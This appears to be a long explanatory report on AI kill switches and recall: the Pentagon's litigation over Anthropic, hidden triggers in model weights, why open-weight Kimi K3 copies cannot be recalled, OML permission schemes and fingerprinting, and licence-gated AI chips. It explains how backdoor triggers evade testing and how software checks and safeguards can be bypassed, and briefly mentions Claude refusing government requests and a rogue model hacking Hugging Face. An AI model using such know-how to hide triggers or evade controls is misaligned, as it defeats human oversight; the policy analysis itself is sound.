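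A switch could also be in the software that loads the weights and passes questions to them. Inspectors can read this code, or replace it with their own program if the supplier gives them enough information. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of every file to confirm that the copy in use matches the one they examined.

The weights are much harder to check. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it saw a particular phrase, and then to give wrong answers or none. Inspectors cannot reliably find such a trigger by examining the model's billions of weights, and tests that imitate everyday work would probably never include the phrase. A five-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would have about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and trying a million per second would take about ten billion years.

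But such a trigger would be a poor kill switch on a classified network. Anthropic can't type the phrase into the Pentagon's system, so it would have to plant the phrase in a document that an analyst might later give Claude, or choose a trigger that would occur anyway, such as a date. It could not pick which operation to disrupt or know whether the trigger had worked. For the models already in use in February, it would also have had to plan the sabotage before they were deployed, while the Pentagon was praising Anthropic's work.

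The Pentagon can therefore come close to proving that a model has no remote switch, but it can't prove that the weights contain no trigger. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a weakness introduced by Anthropic. The government needed that evidence to win the point in court, but its absence doesn't show that the tests would catch a well-hidden trigger.

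This partly supports the government's argument about trust. If tests can't rule out a trigger, the customer is partly relying on the supplier's honesty and may reasonably prefer a supplier it trusts. But the same uncertainty applies to every large language model the Pentagon might buy instead, and the Pentagon's evidence against Anthropic was mostly that the company had publicly disagreed with it. Keeping a second company's model ready for any task that could not wait would protect the Pentagon more directly.

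### Two courts, two results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the first statute concerns covert acts such as sabotage, and that stubbornness over a contract does not make a supplier an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another AI supplier by ordinary means. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The objection is reasonable as a criticism of Anthropic's contract terms, but the control was only contractual.

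The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, within the meaning of the 2018 act, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He and Rao had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

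The government won without showing that a kill switch existed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and that the court relied on the company's role in training and on the updates it could in theory supply. The court also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them. In one case, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov.

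Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read alongside the neighboring terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

The majority's reading could affect many other suppliers. National Law Review points out that the government might now designate a company for being able to cut off online software when a customer doesn't pay, or to send out updates. Google's heartbeat and Microsoft's billing check would fit that description better than Claude Gov does, since both let the supplier stop a model that is already running. The Secretary must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the court accepted Hegseth's preference for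 a "clean break" over a system-by-system review of Claude's uses.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

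The petition still appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. Anthropic's victory in California does not help it at the Pentagon, because Lin ruled on a different statute. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it in defence work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

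## Open-weight models: copies that no one can recall

The Pentagon can keep its copy of Claude running because it controls the surrounding network. Anyone with enough hardware can get similar independence by downloading an open-weight model. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Researchers have tried to build a recall mechanism into models, but they are still far from making one work in a large model.

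Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows why no one can recall the copies of an open-weight model. Moonshot published its 2.8 trillion weights in July 2026. In November, the company published K3.1 Pro, a successor of the same size that it trained from K3. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro ranks first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on users' real tasks. K3 has been public for longer, so its copies are easier to trace.

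### From Moonshot's servers to someone else's

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model in mid-July. It released the weights on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Until then, it could have withdrawn K3 as completely as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 in June.

Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The 96 files total 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Another Hugging Face user also stores a copy, and the *Kimi K3* page on Dell's model hub offers the model for customers' own servers and links to ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site. Moonshot can delete its Hugging Face page, and a court could order these sites to take K3 down, but neither step would delete the copies people have already downloaded.

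Moonshot can also close its own online service, but that would not affect customers who use K3 through NVIDIA, which has offered it as a trial service since 20 August (NVIDIA, 2026). Their access depends on NVIDIA, which would have to obey a US order like the one in June.

The terms that Moonshot AI publishes with K3's weights let anyone who obtains a copy use, change, redistribute or sell it. The terms contain no expiry date and no right of revocation, but they don't call the permission irrevocable, so Moonshot might try to withdraw it in court. Moonshot has clearer power over large hosting companies. A business that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in revenue in any 12 months needs a separate agreement before it can use K3 commercially, and Moonshot could refuse. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt.

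Moonshot can also set stricter terms for its next model. For Kimi K2 in 2025, it added only one condition to a standard open-source license, requiring very large businesses to display the model's name. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to plan for changes in a model's terms, availability or the law. A bank might have to stop using K3 if its government banned the model, even though the software still worked.

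A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that they had run K3 on two machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. SGLang, a program for running models, loaded the weights from a local folder and was ready in about 13 minutes. The user didn't need Moonshot's permission for any of this. Names in the user's scripts suggest that they rented the machines from Amazon, which could have switched them off. A user who owned the machines could disconnect them from the internet and keep running K3 for as long as the hardware lasted, reloading it from a backup after a power cut.

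Users can also change the model. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* page offers a version compressed to 594 gigabytes, 62 per cent smaller than the original. The compression reduces accuracy somewhat. It also changes the files, so a website that blocked only exact copies of Moonshot's files would miss this version and any other altered version.

### Why adding a phone-home check would fail

Weights on their own cannot contact anyone. A phone-home check has to be in a program, and the user chooses which program loads the weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. If Moonshot persuaded vLLM's developers to add a check, users could remove it from the public code or switch to another program, such as SGLang.

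Moonshot supplies some code with the weights, and its suggested commands turn on a setting that lets the loading program run it. Moonshot could add a heartbeat to this code, but users can read and edit it or keep an earlier version, so the heartbeat would stop only those who ran the new code unchanged.

Moonshot could instead encrypt the weights and send a key to approved users. But the owner of an ordinary server can save the decrypted weights while the model runs. If even one user did this and shared the copy, anyone could run K3 without a key. Protected hardware like Gemini's would guard against this, but Moonshot would have to give up open release to use it.

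### OML: a permission for every question

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, proposed a model that anyone could download but that would work properly only with its owner's permission. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where "loyal" means that the model enforces its owner's rules. In their ideal version, each question needs its own permission:

1. The user's software turns the question, x, into a code, h(x), and sends the code to the owner. The question itself can stay private.

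2. If the owner approves, it combines the code with a secret key, k, to produce a permission, p = σ(h(x), k), and sends this back.

3. The user gives the model both x and p. With a valid permission, the answer is nearly as good as the original model's. Without one, it is much worse.

Requiring the owner's permission separately for each question would be a phone-home requirement with no grace period. Users couldn't get permissions in advance for questions they hadn't thought of yet, and the owner could cut somebody off at the next question.

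A permission check is hard to enforce when users can inspect and change everything on their machines. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to mix the check into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would be as hard as training the model again.

They also prove that no such design can be perfectly secure, because a user with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers could reconstruct the model from its answers alone. In their analysis, the number of answers needed to train an imitation grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the acceptable average error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a complex model, halving the acceptable error requires about four times as many answers. The owner would therefore have to ration answers, even to paying customers. Reconstructing a model from its answers resembles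 distillation, which Anthropic and US officials accuse Moonshot of using on American models such as Fable 5 to train K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

A second, more encouraging proof shows that OML is possible if developers can apply indistinguishability obfuscation to AI models. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs is underneath. The proof doesn't provide a version efficient enough to use, so Cheng and colleagues consider more practical substitutes.

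Ordinary obfuscation, the least demanding method, makes the check hard to find among the model's calculations. It is available now and barely slows the model, but nobody can prove that it is secure, and a dedicated attacker may be able to undo it.

Protected hardware is stronger, but the owner has to trust the chip makers, and the model can run only on approved machines. Cheng and colleagues wrote that such hardware was not yet available for models with billions of weights, though Google now uses it for Gemini.

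The third method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user would run the encrypted model, and only the owner could decrypt the answer. This method has the best security proof, but it typically makes calculations 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. In the user's test of K3, a 512-token answer (a few hundred words) took about 28 seconds. With that slowdown, the same answer would take between eight hours and 33 days.

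Cheng and colleagues did test a more modest system, OML 1.0. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that host the model promise to report every use and put down a deposit. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the secret response but has no record of permission for that question, the company loses its deposit. If a host fails to report a fraction α of its use, n independent tests will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If it hides a tenth of its use, 50 tests would catch it about 99.5 per cent of the time.

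In tests on a model with about seven billion weights, the researchers added around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived further training. But K3 is about 400 times larger, and fingerprints only detect misuse afterwards; they don't stop the model. An inspector also can't query a copy running on a private, air-gapped machine.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), by three of the original team, proposes giving control to the community that builds a model instead of to a company. That changes who grants permission, but the permission still has to be technically hard to bypass. No independent team appears to have tested these methods on a large model. So far, nobody can publish a model the size of K3 for people to run on hardware of their choice and still ensure that it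 runs only with the owner's permission. Cheng and colleagues expect full OML to take years of research.

### Did the June withdrawal move users to open-weight models?

After the June withdrawal, Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* told companies to pay for backup options and be ready to switch models immediately. Use of open-weight models rose sharply that summer, though probably not mainly because of the withdrawal.

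The most detailed figures come from Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. The June figures below are from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the August ones from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September ones from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *AI’s 80% Reversal*. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

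| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71% | About 23% |

The rise began before the withdrawal. Open-weight models had about 11 per cent of tokens in April. In May, the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone had 17 per cent, according to Plushcap's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, a summary of an earlier Vercel report. Much of the growth also came after Fable 5 returned. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts the open-weight share at 28.4 per cent on 24 June, twelve days into the withdrawal, and at 62 per cent on 22 August.

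Price is a better explanation. Judging by the June figures, customers paid less than about a tenth as much per token for open-weight models as for closed ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared, and that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model.

Customers also went back to Fable 5. It quickly reached 13.2 per cent of all spending on the gateway in July, and Anthropic as a whole took 65.1 per cent. Fable 5's share fell to 4.9 per cent in August, but more of the teams using it switched to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

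Vercel's figures are also a weak measure of independence because its gateway sends requests to hosted models. A customer who switched from Claude to DeepSeek there still relied on someone else's servers, and a firm that installed a model in its own building would disappear from the data. The figures could therefore miss the customers most worried by the withdrawal, but they give little reason to think there were many of them.

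### Should a developer be able to recall a model?

The best argument against publishing weights is that developers may discover a danger only after they can no longer recall the model. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic could apply a better filter to every user of Fable 5. Moonshot could publish a safer K3, but anyone could keep using the old one. Forkast also warns that users can quickly remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it on air-gapped machines, where nobody can monitor how they use it.

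Defenders of open weights can reply that the models released so far are less dangerous than the best closed ones. In an independent British test, K3's cyber abilities were far behind those of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. IT之家 reported that K3.1 Pro scored 20.7 on ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit security flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4.

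Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solved 81 per cent of the problems in one of the company's security tests, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. The reduction is small, and someone with the weights and enough computing power might be able to train the missing skills back in. For now, the capability gap between open and closed models gives better protection, but a future open-weight model could match today's most dangerous closed ones, and its developer could not recall it.

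Supporters of open weights see copies that can't be recalled as protection against whoever controls the servers. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which publishes the weights of some of its models, argues that an "extreme concentration of power" is itself a danger. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* gives the example of Hugging Face, which had to defend itself after a rogue OpenAI model hacked it, and used a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

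Attackers benefit from unrestricted models too, and a developer can exempt trusted defenders from its restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But those defenders lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June along with everyone else, which is a good reason for them to keep a model that nobody can withdraw.

Cut-offs can also be routine. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that when Anthropic retired two Claude models, applications built on them had to switch to another model or stop working, while companies running open-weight models on their own machines were unaffected. However, those companies need expensive hardware for a model as large as K3, and Cooley warns that they take on responsibility for security and may get no compensation from the developer if something goes wrong.

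Both sides have a point, and which risk matters more depends on the model. The case for publishing K3 looks reasonable if its dangerous abilities are well behind those of models defenders already have. It would be much weaker for a model that could do serious harm nobody could yet defend against, because discovering the danger later would not undo the release.

Careful testing therefore has to come before publication. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro only as a hosted model for twelve days before publishing its weights, so outsiders could look for problems while the company could still withdraw it. The Trump administration, however, has told developers that it will not run its voluntary safety tests on open-weight models.

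## AI chips that need a licence to run

Nobody can recall the published copies of Kimi K3, but each copy needs chips to run. The user who tested K3 needed sixteen of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Some researchers therefore propose moving the permission check from the software into the chip, which is called offline licensing. A chip without a valid licence would stop, whether it was running K3, Claude or a weather simulation. Its owner couldn't get round this by editing the weights or loading them with a different program.

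AI chips that need a licence to run are still mostly proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and rates off-switches in chips as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. The US Congress is close to passing a law against chip smuggling, but it would only help officials find chips, not switch them off.

### How a chip checks its licence

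O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe three parts: a meter that measures the chip's work, a licence that permits a certain amount of it, and a throttle that stops or slows the chip when the licence runs out. In Petrie's 2025 design, the embedded off-switch, the chip gets permission as follows:

1. The chip stores an allowance, which is the amount of work it may still do. The allowance is zero when the power comes on, and it falls with every operation.

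2. To get more, the chip generates a random number and gives it to its owner, who sends it to the authoriser. This could be a national regulator or several countries acting together.

3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, which is the licence.

4. The chip verifies the signature with a public key that the factory built into its circuits. The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so an owner who reads it out of the chip still can't forge a licence.

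5. If the signature is genuine and matches the number the chip has just generated, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.

6. If the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops doing essential work until another licence arrives.

An old licence would work again only if a chip happened to repeat a random number. Petrie imagines a million chips, each with a thousand circuits that renew their licences twice a day for five years. That would take about 3.7 trillion licences, and a new 128-bit number would still have only about one chance in 10²⁶ of matching an old one. (His paper puts the chance ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication.)

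None of these steps needs a live connection, because staff at an air-gapped data centre could carry the number out and the licence back on a storage device. A classified site might object to letting the random numbers out, because somebody could hide stolen data among them. The numbers take up about 10 kilobytes per message, which is enough space for a password, but K3's weights would need more than 150 million messages.

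The earlier paper *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler exchange. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number, and the chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than that of the last one it used. The chip doesn't have to send anything out, so the regulator can issue several licences in advance.

### When the regulator refuses to renew

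Suppose a regulator issues licences for 72 hours of full-speed work, and a data centre requests a new one whenever a chip has 24 hours left, bringing that chip's total to 96 hours. If the regulator refuses all renewals from Monday morning and the chips run continuously at full speed, the first chips, which were about to renew, stop on Tuesday morning, and the last, which had just renewed, stop on Friday morning.

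The allowance is measured in hours of work, not calendar time. An owner who ran the chips for 12 hours a day could stretch 96 hours over eight days, or save them for something important. But a thousand chips with 96 hours each can do at most 96,000 chip-hours of work, and the regulator can calculate that limit before deciding. To keep unused hours, the owner must leave the power on, because in the 2025 design a chip that restarts has no allowance.

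The 2024 design counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre chip, the licence would last about 163 hours, or just under a week. The clock normally keeps ticking while a chip waits for work, so the allowance runs down more like calendar time.

Issuing licences in advance weakens the kill switch, since an owner who had saved a year's worth could keep running the chip for a year after regulators refused to issue more. Petrie suggests that regulators, before issuing new licences, ask for proof by remote attestation that a chip has used its old ones.

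A regulator might refuse licences to a single owner, for instance after inspectors found that some of the owner's chips were missing. It might also refuse them to everyone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes making offline licensing part of a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt very large training runs worldwide. A plain allowance is a crude way to do this, because it treats a chip that analyses hospital scans the same as one in a huge training run. To stop only the training run, the regulator would need to know what each owner was doing and keep licensing owners whose work was harmless.

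### Four designs

Petrie's 2024 design would be the quickest to build because it needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. It works only on chips that already reject firmware their manufacturer hasn't signed, block returns to older versions, and have memory that their owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100, a widely used AI chip, meets these conditions. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that chipmakers could deploy the system within a year.

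The protected memory may be too small to record every used licence. The chip would record each one by permanently changing a fuse, and it may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. The chip could then keep running for up to 18 days or so after renewals stopped. As an alternative, Petrie proposes that the chip request permission with a random number each time it starts, much as in his later design.

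A more serious weakness is that if the manufacturer ever signed firmware with a security hole, an owner who had that version could refuse every later update and keep exploiting the hole. Smugglers who already have chips would also have no reason to install the licensing firmware. Petrie suggests requiring the firmware for warranty coverage and for easier approval of future purchases, but this would influence ordinary companies more than smugglers.

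The embedded off-switch is much harder to remove. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance and licence check. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and then repeat the work on the next chip. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100.

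Petrie would also mix several kinds of block, so that one discovery could not defeat them all. One kind uses no cryptography and instead shares 10,000 secret bits (ones and zeros) with the authoriser. Each monthly licence must contain 50 of these bits, which the block chooses at random. After five years and about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new licence. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year per block.

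The main opponent Ansari has in mind is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock chips by the thousand. A government with its own chip experts would be harder to stop. Ansari points out that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

Petrie and colleagues add such a boundary in their flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design. A second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case and monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. It can therefore require an "operating licence" for particular work, such as a very large training run, and let other work run without one. If it required a licence for all work, it would be a complete off-switch.

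This is the most precise of the designs, but it relies on one processor, which Ansari calls a single point of failure. He also found no published estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues admit that the design could not identify who really benefits from a computation. A company might also evade a size limit by dividing a large system into smaller models, because the processor would detect only one of them.

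The fourth scheme comes from researchers at RAND, an American think tank. As Ansari describes it, a chip whose licence expires keeps working at 1 per cent of its normal performance. He compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of their processors.

If a licence is refused by mistake, slowing the chip does less harm than stopping it, because the owner can still save data and look for the fault. But at 1 per cent of normal speed, 10,000 smuggled chips would together do as much work as 100 licensed ones, which is enough to be useful. The 28-second answer in the K3 test would take about 47 minutes at that speed. That is too slow for conversation, but someone with one dangerous question could tolerate the wait.

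| Design | Hardware needed | Readiness | Weaknesses its proponents admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing (2024) | Existing chips with signed firmware and protected memory | Under a year, by Petrie's estimate | Physical attacks; flaws in any signed version |
| Embedded off-switch (2025) | New chips with thousands of security blocks | Years; no prototype | Faulty blocks could stop legitimate users; buyers must trust the design and the factory |
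| FlexHEG operating licences (2025) | A second processor and a tamper-proof case | Several years for strong physical security | Limited view of what the work is for |
| RAND's 1 per cent scheme (2024) | Secure meters and a throttle; the H100 already has some suitable counters | Needs research, though Intel sells something similar | Owners may tamper with the meter or bypass the throttle |

New hardware would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

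The second four-year period is plausible. Petrie cites research showing that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, chips without the check would provide less than 4 per cent of the total after four years. But they would still provide as much computing power as existed when the scheme began, apart from chips that had worn out. A regulator could then prevent most very large training runs but could not stop people from running K3 on old chips.

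### Lost keys, stolen keys and cut cables

A chip that needs permission to run can also stop by mistake. A table in Petrie's 2025 paper lists dangers that arise outside the chip. If somebody destroyed every copy of the authoriser's secret key, nobody could issue licences and the chips would stop permanently. A thief who copied the key could license any chip, which would make the switch useless. If communications failed for long enough, legitimate owners would run out of allowance.

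To avoid losing the key, he recommends encrypted backups in different parts of the world. To prevent its theft, he recommends purpose-built security devices, guarded buildings, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign each licence. In case communications fail, he proposes longer licences, satellite links and couriers with storage devices.

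Some of these remedies conflict, since every backup is another copy that could be stolen. Requiring several signatures creates a similar problem. Suppose, for example, that three governments hold one key each, and that each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen and a 1 per cent chance of being permanently lost in a given year, all independently.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that lost keys stop every chip | Who can stop a chip by refusing |
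|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | About 3% | 0.0001% | Only all three together |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | Any two together |
| All three | 0.0001% | About 3% | Any one alone |

Requiring two signatures out of three gives good protection against both the theft and the loss of a key. The risks would be higher if the governments stored their keys in the same kind of device, because one flaw could then expose all three.

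The last column would probably cause the most argument. Petrie and colleagues consider all three kinds of rule and describe requiring all or a majority of governments to sign as a way to ensure international accountability. But if every government must sign, each has a kill switch over the others' chips. If one signature is enough, the US government could not stop a chip that the Chinese government was willing to license.

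Replacing a stolen key would be difficult in the embedded design. The factory builds the public key into the circuits, so chips already sold would keep accepting the thief's licences. Using a different key for each batch would limit the damage to one batch. With firmware licensing, the manufacturer could send out a new public key, but an owner who wanted to use the thief's licences would refuse the update.

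Longer licences also help less than Petrie's table suggests. In his 2025 design, a chip loses its whole allowance when it loses power. If a storm cut a data centre's power and communications, its chips would need new licences as soon as the power returned, even if their old ones had several days left. The couriers would then matter more than the length of the licence. The 2024 design is less vulnerable to this, because a chip can store unused licences and start on the next one after a power cut.

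The authoriser could also abuse its position. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules for the chips gains great power over their use very cheaply. They suggest limiting this power with a "bill of rights", a set of basic rules that a chip falls back on if its licence expires. For example, small groups of chips could keep working, and so could any chip running a model that the authorities had approved as safe. These rules would protect owners from an arbitrary refusal, but regulators could not reliably correct a mistake in them later. If regulators approved a model that turned out to be dangerous, some chips might go on running it.

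### China's questions about the H20

In the summer of 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of having already built an off-switch into the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*, China's internet regulator summoned the company after the United States lifted restrictions on the chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor that could work as a remote kill switch. The regulator attributed the claim to American AI experts, according to the news report *Nvidia warns of disaster*.

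Nvidia denied that its H20 chips had a kill switch. Customers could check part of this denial themselves. A chip with offline licensing would stop working unless its owner kept supplying licences, so H20 owners would have noticed such a requirement. A hidden stop command would be harder to rule out, but it could not reach chips in an air-gapped data centre.

In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber argued against kill switches in general, writing that they would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. He compared them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

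The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly fair. The Clipper Chip gave officials access to private messages, but a licence check doesn't give the regulator access to the owner's data, and Petrie's main design doesn't store a secret on the chip. However, Reber also warned of single points of failure, and the authoriser's key is one unless several parties share control of it.

Reber also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Supporters of offline licensing could accept the comparison and reply that they want such a control only for unusually dangerous vehicles. But Nvidia's chips are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, as Reber pointed out, so any rule would have to define very carefully which chips it covered.

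Beijing's reaction weakens one commercial argument for licensing. Petrie hoped in 2024 that chipmakers would accept licensing in return for permission to sell to customers whom export rules exclude. If Chinese officials object to a kill switch they only suspect exists, they are unlikely to welcome one that Washington openly controls. The argument is stronger for sales to third countries. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government worried about smuggling through a third country might let sales there continue if it could find and deactivate diverted chips.

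Even friendly governments might refuse chips that need a licence to run, particularly after losing Fable 5 in June. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable that one country could disable their chips. He rates the political feasibility of remote disablement as speculative, lower than its technical feasibility.

### The Chip Security Act: finding chips without stopping them

American lawmakers at first discussed both tracking chips and disabling them. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, planned a bill to verify where exported chips were and to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under the export rules, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters noted that preventing startup would be technically harder.

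Location checks usually work by timing a signal. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply to prove its identity, and the computer measures the delay. Suppose the computer is in Singapore and the chip should be in Malaysia. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and therefore not in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network could also explain it. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such computers could run these checks for under $1 million over several years.

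A location check by itself only produces a report, so a smuggled chip keeps working even if it responds from Shenzhen or doesn't respond at all. Officials can investigate the buyer, prosecute the smugglers or block further sales, but they can't shut the chip down remotely. The check becomes a kill switch only if the chip also stops working when it can't confirm its location.

Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It did not require an off-switch, but Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted that later security measures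 under the bill could include one.

Lawmakers then loosened the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relied on a press release from the bill's supporters, described location verification as mandatory.

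ZDNet Korea's account fits the legislative texts better. A June version (US House of Representatives, 2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for verifying whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. Another House draft accepts on-site audits and company certifications as well as timed signals, so an exporter could comply by counting chips in a warehouse.

The semiconductor industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, opposed even this as untested and possibly unworkable. But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply, though never in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes of location checks already exist on H100 chips.

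Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, in late 2025 the company was developing software that customers could install to estimate where their chips were. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use this software, now called Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts the number of data-centre chips covered at more than 100,000. Neither report describes a way for Nvidia to use the software to turn off a chip.

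The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, although the White House had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to keep the act in the final bill. It describes the act's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

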